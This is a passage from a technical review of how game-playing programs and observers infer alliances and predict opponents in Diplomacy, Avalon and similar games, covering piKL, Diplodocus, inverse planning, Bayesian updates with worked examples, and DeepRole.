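The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The human probability comes from an imitation model. The value is the player's expected score from the action, given what the others are likely to do, so piKL has to compute all players' policies together.

Suppose England can either support France or attack it. People in England's position give support with probability 0.6 and attack with probability 0.4, but support is worth 0.2 to England and an attack is worth 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the calculation is:

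support: 0.6 × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.4

attack: 0.4 × exp(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.4 × 148.4 = 59.4

probability of support = 4.4 / (4.4 + 59.4) = 7%

The same calculation with other values of λ gives:

| λ | Probability of support | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 59% | 41% |

A player with a small λ goes for the higher score almost regardless of custom, while one with a large λ does what people usually do. If the human probabilities were all equal, the rule would reduce to quantal response, an older model from economics in which people make mistakes but make serious ones less often.

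Jacob and colleagues found that with λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.001, it was stronger and predicted people better than search without a penalty. In chess and Go, a similar combination of search and imitation predicted people slightly better than imitation alone, with accuracy rising from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900. In Diplomacy, it brought no clear gain in accuracy, but piKL has the advantage as an opponent model of also taking consequences into account. If France leaves a supply centre open in a way that people rarely do, the imitation model has seen few examples, but the value of taking the centre should still raise the predicted probability of an attack.

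Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL to allow for different kinds of player. Their program, Diplodocus, treats each of the other players as equally likely to have a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and averages over these possibilities. If England in the example were equally likely to have a λ of 0.1 or 1, the predicted probability of support would be halfway between 7% and 53%, or 30%. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with the smallest λ, so it plays close to a best response against players modelled as partly guided by habit. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it by self-play in which the same method held every copy close to human play.

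One could also learn each player's λ from its moves. If England supports France in the example, the probability that its λ is 1 rises from 50% to 88%. Diplodocus instead uses the same four values for every player after the first turn, whatever moves they make.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. The programs were two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to play a best response to an imitation model. The ranks are among the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

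| Program | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even clearly better than BRBot. But in separate games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. The comparison with DORA is clearer, since DORA had learned without human games and did roughly as well as an average participant.

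Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Diplodocus keeps no record of who its partners are, so a program doesn't need such a record to be an attractive partner.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also simulate another player. Its training text includes accounts of alliances and betrayals, so it may need fewer games to learn from. *DipLLM* suggests that this general knowledge is not enough for Diplomacy. The paper's program, also called DipLLM, chooses orders one unit at a time, like DipNet. Before any special training, it scored 9.9% against six copies of DipNet, below the par of 14.3%. Its developers then had DipNet play games, used piKL to estimate the values of the possible orders, and trained the language model to match the resulting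 policy, which raised its score to 29.4%.

DipLLM also scored slightly higher than Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta AI that can negotiate with people by message. In no-press games among several programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using search during play. DipLLM used an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. But it was trained on piKL's results, so its play will tend to reflect the assumptions about players' behaviour built into piKL.

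In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to represent each opponent's reasoning as a structural causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. At first the arrows run directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each action, the language model suggests what the opponent may have been thinking, and the program adds these ideas to the diagram as intermediate steps. The program merges steps that mean the same thing and keeps the ones that come up most often.

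For England's support into Burgundy, such a diagram might start with "Germany has an army in Munich", lead to "England expects Germany to enter Burgundy" and then "England wants Germany kept out", and end with the support order. To predict the next order, the language model works through the diagram one step at a time. At each step, it uses examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

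Cao and colleagues tried this in three games against other language-model agents. In one, players choose a number from 1 to 100 and try to come closest to 80% of the average. Their method won 53% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the next best method, in which an agent reasons about what other players expect others to do. In an auction game, agents using their method survived an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1. The method also beat the alternatives in Undercover, where players give verbal clues and try to work out who has a different secret word.

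The team then added the parts of the method one by one in the number game, against an opponent that reasons step by step:

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With pruning of rarely used steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples | 25.3% | 61% |

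The direct arrows reduced the prediction error most, but the intermediate steps raised the win rate most. The finished opponent model was also useful to other language models. When LLaMA-3-8B, a much smaller language model, used an opponent model that GPT-4o had built, its prediction error fell from 76.1% to 45.8% and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the scores are dated, but a reusable, written-out opponent model may well still help.

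People can read the diagram, which helps in finding allies because it can include a step such as "England regards France as a partner". But that step may be wrong even when the prediction is right, and the program stores all the reasoning behind each correct prediction. If it predicts England's support on the assumption that England is friendly, and England gives the support only to hurt Germany, the program will save the mistaken explanation as a good example. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are patterns inferred from observation and may not reflect how the opponent decides. They didn't test the method in Diplomacy or any other game where alliances form and break without words.

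### When a player needs an explicit estimate of alliance

A program can play at a high level without keeping a running estimate of the probability that each other player is an ally, as SearchBot, Diplodocus and DipLLM do. Albert, the strongest of the older rule-based programs, does build up alliances and trust between powers, even without messages, but it lost badly to DipNet, which has no such estimate. Paquette and colleagues report that a single DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six Alberts, while a single Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. The two programs differ in almost every other way, so Albert's estimates may still have helped it.

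One reason is that for a single turn, France only needs to know how likely each English order is. It doesn't matter whether England would give the order as an ally (A) or as a rival (R):

P(m) = P(A) × P(m | A) + P(R) × P(m | R)

A network trained on thousands of games can estimate P(m) directly. The board and the latest orders already contain much of the information that an estimate of alliance would summarise.

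This argument is weaker when France has to predict two players at once. Suppose England and Germany are each 50% likely to attack France this turn, and France can hold off either one but not both. If they decide independently, France faces a double attack with probability 0.25. If they are allies who always attack together, the probability is 0.5, even though each is still 50% likely to attack. Anthony and colleagues ran into a version of this problem because a network that predicts each player separately loses the connections between the players' choices. In FPPI-2, they preserved some of these connections by drawing all the opponents' orders from the same earlier version of the program.

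It is also weaker when France plans several turns ahead. Gray and colleagues noticed that when one power was about to win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop the leader. They suggest that the short list of actions SearchBot considered may not have included any that would prevent the loss, and that it had less data about late positions. They also suggest that, because its network received only the board and the most recent orders, it may not have been able to predict how the others would react to being attacked. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, criticised a game in which SearchBot played Italy, attacked Austria early, stopped, and later tried again. Anthony and colleagues list reciprocity and signalling through moves among the problems their agents leave unsolved.

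The tournaments and ratings measured only how well these programs scored, so they also can't show whether the programs can infer who is allied with whom. An observer who wants to detect collusion in poker, for example, needs an explicit estimate of the alliances. So does an Avalon player, because the game has no board on which alliances could become visible. DeepRole does keep explicit probabilities for the teams.

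Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer some more general evidence that the best thing to model depends on the game. They argue that a rock-paper-scissors player only needs to predict the opponent's next action, while a chess player also has to think about future positions. Their program learns to predict the opponents' actions and observations, future states of the game and its own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each prediction. Across tasks that included a simple form of poker and a football game with six opponents, it did as well as or better than programs that always modelled the same thing. However, they assumed that each opponent's policy stays fixed, which is not true of a Diplomacy player who changes sides.

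A player who does want an explicit estimate can get only part of what Bayes' rule requires from the programs described here. They predict what England will do, averaged over the possibilities that it is an ally or a rival, but calculating the likelihood ratio requires a separate prediction for each case. One way to get these is to run the same search with different assumptions about what England values. In the piKL example with λ at 0.1, an England that cares only about its own score supports France 7% of the time. Suppose the support would be worth 0.4 to France and the attack would leave France with nothing. If England, as an ally, counts France's score as much as its own, support is worth 0.6 to it and an attack 0.5, and it supports France 80% of the time.

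A pretended ally counts only its own score, but it looks further ahead and includes what it could gain later from being trusted. Its predicted moves will therefore be close to an ally's until it would gain more from betrayal than from waiting. The rule's human probability of 0.6 for support comes from a mixture of friends and rivals, so it will make the two policies look more alike than they are unless the imitation model accounts for the relationship.

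## Turning predictions into a probability of alliance

An observer can use *inverse planning* to predict players' moves under each possible relationship. The observer assumes that players choose actions that serve their aims, works out what each player would do under each hypothesis about who is on whose side, and compares these predictions with the observed moves. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extended this method to groups, whereas most earlier work had dealt with one or two people.

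### Building hypotheses about teams

Shum and colleagues build their hypotheses from three operations. *Best response* gives the policy of a player acting alone. *Joint planning* treats several players as if one planner controlled them all to maximize the team's total reward. Each member then plays its part, even at a loss to itself, provided its teammates gain more than it loses. *Replacement* gives some players fixed policies, so that the others can treat them as part of the environment. This reduces a three-player game to a game for two players, or for one.

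The calculations also have to start from a player who ignores everybody else, such as one who moves at random or takes whatever looks best nearby.

To model the hypothesis that England and France are allied against Germany, the observer replaces Germany with a simple policy of this kind, which leaves a two-player game. It then plans jointly for England and France in that game to get a policy for England as an ally of France. For the hypothesis that England is on its own, the observer replaces both France and Germany with simple policies and finds England's best response.

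The observer can also use these results as inputs to further steps. For example, it can find Germany's best response to the joint policies of England and France, which gives the policy Germany would follow if it expected the two to work together. It can also model a player who expects one partner to betray the group. Shum and colleagues call these structures *Composable Team Hierarchies*. The steps could continue indefinitely, so the observer has to limit their number.

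An older approach, level-K reasoning, has no joint planning. Each player chooses its best response to the others, assuming they reason one step less deeply than it does. Such a player never gives anything up for a partner, so an observer who considered only level-K players could not explain a genuine sacrifice.

### The noisy-choice rule

Planning gives every action a value, but Bayes' rule needs probabilities. Shum and colleagues convert values into probabilities with a noisy-choice rule:

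P(action | hypothesis) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that hypothesis)

The number β (beta) measures how consistently the observer expects players to choose the better action. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. The rule matches piKL's when all the human probabilities are equal and β is 1/λ. Unlike a best response, the rule gives every action some probability.

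To combine several moves, the observer multiplies their probabilities:

P(hypothesis | moves) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(move 1 | hypothesis) × P(move 2 | hypothesis) × …

An imitation model or a language model could also provide the move probabilities, as long as it makes separate predictions for allies and rivals.

### A worked example

Player A wants to know whether player B is an ally. Each turn, B can support A, hold, or attack A, and these moves have the following invented values:

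| B's move | Value to B | Value to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hold | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A self-interested B considers only its own value, so it ranks the moves 1, 2 and 3. An allied B considers the total, so it ranks them 3, 2 and 0. With β at 1, the probability of support is:

if B is allied: exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(0)] = 20.1 / 28.5 = 0.71

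if B is self-interested: exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(2) + exp(3)] = 2.7 / 30.2 = 0.09

Support is therefore about 7.8 times as likely from an ally. Suppose A begins with a probability of 0.2 (odds of 0.25) that B is an ally. One support raises the odds to 1.96 (a probability of 0.66). The table gives the results for all three moves.

| B's move | Probability if allied | Probability if self-interested | Likelihood ratio | Probability of alliance afterwards |
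|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.71 | 0.09 | 7.8 | 0.66 |
| Hold | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| Attack | 0.035 | 0.67 | 0.053 | 0.01 |

A second support raises the probability to 0.94. A hold barely changes it, because holding is the middle option for both kinds of player. An attack is 19 times as likely from a self-interested player as from an ally, so it outweighs one support. If B supports A and then attacks, the probability falls to 0.09, below its starting value. If B attacks after two supports, it falls to 0.45.

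A should also use these probabilities to predict B's next move. After one support, B is more likely to be an ally, but there is still a 0.34 probability that it is self-interested. An ally would attack next turn with a probability of 0.035, but averaging over both hypotheses gives a probability of 0.25. If A treated B as an ally, it would underestimate the probability of an attack by a factor of seven.

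The results depend heavily on β:

| β | Likelihood ratio of support | Alliance after one support | Alliance after two supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

When β is 0.2, A expects B to choose poorly so often that a self-interested B might well support A by mistake. B would have to support A nine times in a row to raise the probability of an alliance to 0.93.

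### Three hunters, two stags and two hares

Shum and colleagues tested whether their method's inferences match people's. They designed nine scenes in which three hunters move around a grid containing two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point. At least two hunters must enter a stag's square at the same time to catch it, and they share 20 points. The hares stay still, but the stags move away from nearby hunters, so the hunters have to corner them. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything.

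In the first experiment, 37 people in the United States watched the scenes unfold a few moves at a time. At three points in each scene, they used a slider to rate how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating. The program made the same judgments with β at 1 and equal prior probabilities for all its hypotheses. In the second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move, and the researchers set β at 5 because people were now choosing a single answer. *Theory of Minds* gives these results, where the error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1:

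| Judgment | Method | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is cooperating | Average over all hypotheses | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Who is cooperating | Best-fitting hypothesis only | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Next move | Average over all hypotheses | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Next move | Best-fitting hypothesis only | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Next move | Level-K reasoning | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Averaging over the hypotheses clearly helped with judgments about teams, because people were often unsure and the best-fitting hypothesis alone cannot represent that uncertainty. Averaging made little difference to predictions of the next move, but removing joint planning made those predictions much worse.

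A single move was often enough to reveal the teams, and could also reverse an earlier judgment. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another to help catch a stag, then turned back for a hare. The participants' judgments and the program's inferences both changed immediately.

In another scene, however, people were quicker than the program to conclude that two hunters were working together. Shum and colleagues matched people's judgments more closely by giving cooperation a higher prior probability, so people may expect more cooperation. In general, the program's answers were closer to 0 or 1, while people changed their minds more slowly and with less confidence.

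The experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that they are right about alliances. The hunters also had to meet in one place to cooperate, so an observer might have done well just by noticing which hunters were moving toward the same stag. Shum and colleagues proposed later tests with doors and blocked paths, where this shortcut would fail. Two hunters who share a stag get ten points each, compared with one for a hare, so they have little reason to betray each other, whereas an ally in Diplomacy often has a reason to.

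Language models also seem to judge their partners better when they explicitly estimate their partners' traits. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), language-model agents played a stag-hunt game and inferred how cooperative and competent their partners were. Explicit inference raised their F1 score for judging cooperativeness from 0.52 to 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by betraying a cooperative partner, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.73.

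### Other explanations for the same move

An alliance can make a player care about its partner's reward, and it can also change how undesirable an action is to the player. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied this second effect with everyday stories about two people. In one, the pair buy a burrito from a food truck. They might walk away, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or both bite from the same burrito. Biting from the same burrito saves effort, but most people would find it uncomfortable with a new colleague.

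The model treats the pair as one planner and values each action as follows:

value = (desire × how far the action satisfies it) − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Desire, risk and intimacy range from 0 to 1. Risk is how exposed the action leaves the two people to each other, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. The researchers also fitted a weight for each part of the value. A language model generated other actions the pair could have taken and rated every option for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the desire. The noisy-choice rule then gave the probability of each action, with β fixed at 1.

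Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States. Participants rated their beliefs before and after reading what the pair did. Some knew the pair's relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food, while others knew how much the pair wanted it and inferred the relationship. Two experiments used situations other than food, such as sharing a sleeping bag or talking about a painful breakup.

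Participants took biting from the same burrito as a sign that a pair were close, but as a weaker sign when the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get, because either fact could also explain the choice. Only the full model reproduced this pattern. A version without discomfort could not infer the relationship at all, and a version with only discomfort got the direction right but did not account for hunger and effort. For stories it had not been fitted to, the full model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in belief, close to the highest correlation that the variation among participants allowed. However, the researchers added one adjustment after seeing the data, which gave more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question.

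The same thing happens with player B. Suppose B's unit has no better move, so that supporting A is worth 3 to B instead of 1. The probability of support rises to 0.95 for an ally, but it also rises to 0.42 for a self-interested player. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.8 to 2.2, and one support raises the probability of alliance only from 0.2 to 0.36.

Intimacy and alliance are different. Chen and colleagues point out that coworkers, or members of the same political party, can care a great deal about each other's success and still be quite formal. The closest equivalent to intimacy in Diplomacy may be leaving a supply centre undefended next to a neighbour, a risk that trust makes easier to accept. It is weaker evidence of trust if the player urgently needed the army elsewhere.

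Other researchers have inferred relationships along with players' goals. The program in *PHASE* (2021) does this from videos of agents that may be friendly or may hinder each other. Once two agents are in contact, it is often unclear what one is stopping the other from doing, but the earlier part of the video, when they were far apart, can reveal what each wanted. Similarly, Austria may learn more about Russia's aims from the turns before their armies met in Galicia than from the collisions there.

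### The number of possible teams

Three players can form five sets of teams: all together, all separate, or any of three pairs against the remaining player. Five players can form 52, and seven can form 877. Diplomacy has even more possibilities, because England may be allied with both France and Russia while those two are at war. If each of the 21 pairs of powers can be allied or not, there are more than two million combinations. Avalon is much easier, because the rules fix the size of the teams and DeepRole only has to consider 60 ways of dealing the roles.

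Each hypothesis also needs its own planning calculation, and Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of players. They suggest examining a random sample of hypotheses, or using visible signs of group membership to rule some out, although these could introduce bias. In Diplomacy, an observer could ignore alliances that would not yet change anyone's moves, such as one between England and Turkey on the first turn.

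Keeping a separate probability for each player instead loses the connections between players, as with the double attack by England and Germany. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives the example of two players who each behave in one of two ways, but never in the same way at the same time. An observer who tracks them separately will give a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, two of which never happen. Tracking the combinations directly solves this, but with six other players and three possible roles for each, the observer has to track 729 combinations instead of 18 separate probabilities.

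### Alliances that change

Multiplying the probabilities of all the moves assumes that the relationship stays the same throughout the game. Suppose B supports A five times and then changes sides. Using the full history, A is still 95% sure of the alliance after two attacks in a row.

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Before including each new move, A can raise the likelihood ratio from the earlier moves to the power of 0.8. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a paper about tuning communication in computer clusters, uses a similar discount on its measurements and gives the effective memory as 1 / (1 − discount factor). With a factor of 0.8, A's effective memory is about five moves.

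| After five supports and then | Probability of alliance, full history | Probability of alliance, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.9999 | 0.996 |
| one attack | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| two attacks | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| three attacks | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The discount makes A quicker to notice a betrayal, but also quicker to give up on a real ally after one odd move.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* examines another remedy, which is to add the probabilities of the moves under each hypothesis instead of multiplying them. This works if a player keeps switching between types of behaviour that are predictable and never overlap. Multiplication fails in that case, because each type soon makes a move that the other never would, and both probabilities drop to zero. But if the types overlap, addition can give the wrong answer forever. In the example of A and B, one support would raise the probability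 of alliance to 0.66, where it would stay even after a hundred more.

A third option is to include the chance of a change in the model. Suppose A is 94% sure of the alliance after two supports, and believes that an ally defects with probability 0.10 each turn and a rival becomes an ally with probability 0.05. Before seeing the next move, A should lower its estimate to:

0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.85

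If B then attacks, the probability falls to 0.23, compared with 0.45 if A had assumed that B never changes sides. This method needs an estimate of how often players switch, which is much harder to get than a discount factor.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses a method of this kind in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players' actions sometimes go wrong. A player who means to cooperate may betray its partner by accident, and the partner sees only the result. Mahadew and Shock show that the partner should think a single betrayal was probably an accident only if its prior probability that the player meant to cooperate was higher than 1 minus the error rate. If errors happen 10% of the time, the partner must have been more than 90% sure that the player meant to cooperate. Diplomacy has no such random errors, but players do misread the map or enter the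 wrong order.

Their program did better than one that took actions at face value when its partner played tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last action), and it kept this advantage until the error rate reached 25%. But when two copies of the program played each other, raising the error rate from 10% to 15% cut cooperation sharply, to only about a quarter of rounds. Each copy treated the other's mistakes as signs of hostility and retaliated, which gave the other copy real evidence of hostility. Two Diplomacy players who both watch closely for betrayal could end their alliance in the same way, even though neither wanted to.

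### How consistently players choose

Shum and colleagues chose β themselves and used different values in their two experiments. Estimating it from a player's moves seems better, but Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) explain in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that this is difficult because the noisy-choice rule depends only on β multiplied by the values. A careful player with little at stake can therefore behave exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. In the example, values of 3, 2 and 0 with β at 1 give the same predictions as values of 15, 10 and 0 with β at 0.2.

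Virk and colleagues solve the problem in two-player games by fixing the overall scale of the values. If they choose the wrong scale, the estimate of β is also wrong, but the estimated relative importance of the player's aims is still correct. In Diplomacy, the final scores offer a natural scale, although players may also care about revenge or about finishing the game quickly.

In the example, a wrong β changes how quickly A becomes convinced, but support is evidence of an alliance for any β above zero. Errors elsewhere in the model can be more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that when a program infers a person's goals from behaviour, very small errors in the assumed link between goals and choices can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. Choosing between two specified hypotheses is easier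 than working out everything a player wants, but it also relies on an assumed link between goals and choices.

If an observer has to guess how consistent another player is, it is probably safer to guess low. In the grid-world experiments of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program that had only a few examples of an expert's behaviour predicted the expert's best actions most accurately when it assumed the expert was less consistent than was true. A Diplomacy player also has few examples, since an alliance may last only a handful of turns.

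The observer can also average over several values of β, as Diplodocus does with λ. If A considers β equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, one support raises the probability of alliance to 0.44, between the 0.28 and 0.66 that the two values give separately.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so posterior beliefs "are no measure of truth" (*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*). If all the hypotheses are wrong, their probabilities still add up to 1, and the least bad one can look almost certain.

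Suppose B has left the game without telling anyone, so its unit holds every turn. Each hold is 1.06 times as likely from an ally as from a non-ally, so a single hold barely changes the probability of alliance, but 20 holds raise it from 0.2 to 0.45, and 50 raise it to 0.82. Yet either kind of player would hold only about a quarter of the time, so neither fits a unit that holds every turn.

A can protect itself by adding a hypothesis that B chooses at random, which is the same as setting β to zero. A random player would hold a third of the time, which fits a long series of holds better than either of the other hypotheses. Even with a prior probability of 0.05, this hypothesis would reach 0.95 after 20 holds. B isn't choosing at random, but A would at least know that something was wrong with the other two hypotheses. A also needs a separate hypothesis for a player who is only pretending to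 be an ally, because such a player would choose support for reasons that neither column of values includes.

Mixed behaviour causes a similar problem. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), which covers games such as poker, notes that the posterior can converge on one strategy from a list even when the opponent is using a mixture of them. If B supports A ten times and attacks ten times, in any order, A will be more than 99.99% sure that B is self-interested, even though a self-interested B would support A only about twice in 20 moves.

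A player who fits none of the hypotheses can also mislead the observer with a single move. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining program that estimates how patient its opponent is, on a scale where 1 means the opponent doesn't mind waiting. One demand from an erratic opponent moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and the program responded with a large concession instead of a fair offer. Its developers then made it move only part of the way toward each new estimate, with larger steps as it saw more offers. In a test against a rational opponent whose patience was not among the program's hypotheses, this reduced the average error after three consistent offers from 0.053 to 0.023. A player judging alliances could likewise make only a partial adjustment after a stranger's first friendly order.

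## Finding hidden teams when some actions are secret

In one way, it is easier to find allies in Avalon than in Diplomacy. Nobody changes sides, so an observer doesn't have to discount older evidence. But the most revealing actions are the cards that players lay on a mission, and the others see only how many were fail cards. An observer has to work out who played which card while also working out who is on which team.

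DeepRole, the Avalon program of Serrino and colleagues, infers hidden teams with a form of inverse planning. It keeps a probability for every possible assignment of roles. With five players, there are ten possible pairs of Spies. Either Spy can be the Assassin, and any of the three Resistance members can be Merlin, so there are 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 assignments, all equally likely at the start.

### How DeepRole updates its beliefs

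After each vote, proposal or mission, DeepRole recalculates the probability of each deal:

P(deal | record) ∝ P(deal) × L × P(player 1's actions | deal) × … × P(player 5's actions | deal)

L is 0 if the public record makes the deal impossible, and 1 otherwise. The other probabilities come from strategies that DeepRole computes for all five players, and each depends on what the player would know under that deal. For example, if a deal makes player 2 Merlin and players 3 and 4 the Spies, DeepRole uses the probability that a Merlin who sees those two Spies would vote as player 2 did.

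A player can be in only 15 states of knowledge: an ordinary Resistance member, Merlin seeing one of six possible pairs of Spies, the Assassin with one of four possible partners, or the other Spy with one of four possible partners. DeepRole calculates how likely each player's actions are in each of these states, then multiplies the results. This is fast, but it treats the players' secret cards as independent even though the mission result connects them.

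Suppose players 1 and 2 go on the first mission and one fail card turns up. Player 5, an ordinary Resistance member, has six possible pairs of Spies to consider. Suppose also, for illustration, that a Spy on a mission plays fail half the time. If exactly one of the two is a Spy, that player must have played the fail card, and the probability of this is 0.5. If both are Spies, the probability of exactly one fail card is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.5.

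The calculation goes wrong for the pair who stayed behind. If players 3 and 4 are the Spies, players 1 and 2 belong to the Resistance and can only have played success. Each does so with probability 1, so the result is 1 × 1 = 1. This accounts for each player's card but leaves out the fact that the mission failed.

| Spies | Number of pairs | Likelihood | Probability of each pair without L | Probability of each pair with L |
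|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One of them, and player 3 or 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Players 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

Without the logical step, the one impossible pair becomes the most likely. Player 5 would suspect players 3 and 4 (probability 0.57 each) more than players 1 and 2, who went on the failed mission (0.43 each). Setting L to 0 for the impossible pair corrects this, giving probabilities of 0.4 each for players 3 and 4 and 0.6 each for players 1 and 2.

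Votes then help distinguish players who are equally suspect by logic alone. Suppose player 4 voted for this team and player 3's vote was uninformative. If a Spy approves a team that includes its partner with probability 0.9, and a Resistance member approves the same team with probability 0.6, player 4's vote raises the probability that player 4 is a Spy from 0.4 to 0.5. The probability for player 3 falls to 0.33, because there are exactly two Spies, so a higher probability for one player means a lower total for the others.

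A probability of zero is risky when it comes from a model of behaviour, because people do things that models rule out. Here it comes from the rules, which is much safer as long as the record is accurate, but records of real games can be wrong. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the log of one game, in a collection of 20 between people, shows four Good players failing a mission, which the rules forbid. An observer who trusted that log would have eliminated the true teams.

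### How much logic settles without a model of behaviour

A failed mission proves that at least one Spy was on the team. An observer who was on the team learns more. In one game that Saad and colleagues describe, the observer, a Good player, went on the first mission with player 4 and it failed, so player 4 had to be Evil. The second mission, made up of the other three players, also failed, so player 4's partner was one of those three, but the mission results did not show which one.

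A Spy can play success to gain trust, so a successful mission rules out nobody. Elimination therefore often leaves several possible pairs of Spies. Saad and colleagues generated 250 five-player games and counted how many of the six pairs possible from one Good player's viewpoint were still consistent with the mission results at the end. One pair remained in 12 games, two or three in 103, and four or more in 135, including 44 in which all six remained. The researchers had fixed the sequences of successes and failures in advance, so the proportions may differ in games between people.

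To go further, an observer has to judge how likely a Spy and a Resistance member would each have been to vote, propose and play as they did. Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with LogicBot, a program that only lists the deals consistent with the record. As a Resistance member, LogicBot picks one of these at random and proposes the players who are on its side in that deal. At tables that already had at least two copies of DeepRole, another DeepRole won more often in the remaining seat than LogicBot or any of the four other programs they tested.

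### Where the strategies come from

DeepRole gets its strategies from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that researchers developed for games with hidden information and used in the strongest poker programs. It starts with arbitrary strategies for all the players and repeatedly improves them:

1. For every state of knowledge, it calculates how well the player does with its current strategy and how well it would have done by choosing each available action instead.
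2. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the regret. If the total falls below zero, this version of the method resets it to zero.
3. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their regrets.
4. After many rounds, DeepRole averages the strategies, leaving out the early ones.

Suppose a Spy on a two-person mission has a regret of 1 for playing fail and 3 for playing success, perhaps because a failure this early would expose it. In the next round it plays fail a quarter of the time. If the final average were also a quarter, the belief update would use 0.25 instead of the invented 0.5. DeepRole uses the same calculation to choose its own moves and to interpret everyone else's.

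The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights these results by how likely the deal and the other players' choices are to lead to each situation, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. A player can therefore learn what to do in a situation that its current strategy would rarely reach.

CFR approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it may not in games with more players. Avalon has two opposing sides but five players, two of whom don't know who their teammates are at the start, so Serrino and colleagues had to test whether the strategies were any good.

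The whole game is also far too large to search. A game can last 25 proposals, each with ten possible teams and 16 combinations of votes that produce a given result. That makes 160^25 sequences, or more than 10^55, before counting any secret information. DeepRole therefore searches only as far as the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that.

It has 45 of these value networks, one for each combination of missions won, missions lost and proposals made in the current round. Each network takes the proposer's identity and the probabilities of the 60 deals as input, and estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under each deal. A fixed calculation then converts these chances into the value of the position for every player in every state of knowledge.

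Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. For the last stage, CFR can search to the end of the game, and its results become training examples for that stage's network. CFR can then use this network to solve the stage before, and so on back to the first proposal. Each network learned from 120,000 randomly generated situations. The training used no human games and took about two days on 480 processor cores.

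### What removing parts of DeepRole showed

Serrino and colleagues made two weaker versions of the program. One lacked the part of the network that estimates winning chances and used a more general design, like an earlier poker program's. The other also lacked the logical step in the belief update. They then simulated a population of players who switch to whichever version wins more. The full program was the strongest, and the version without the logical step was the weakest.

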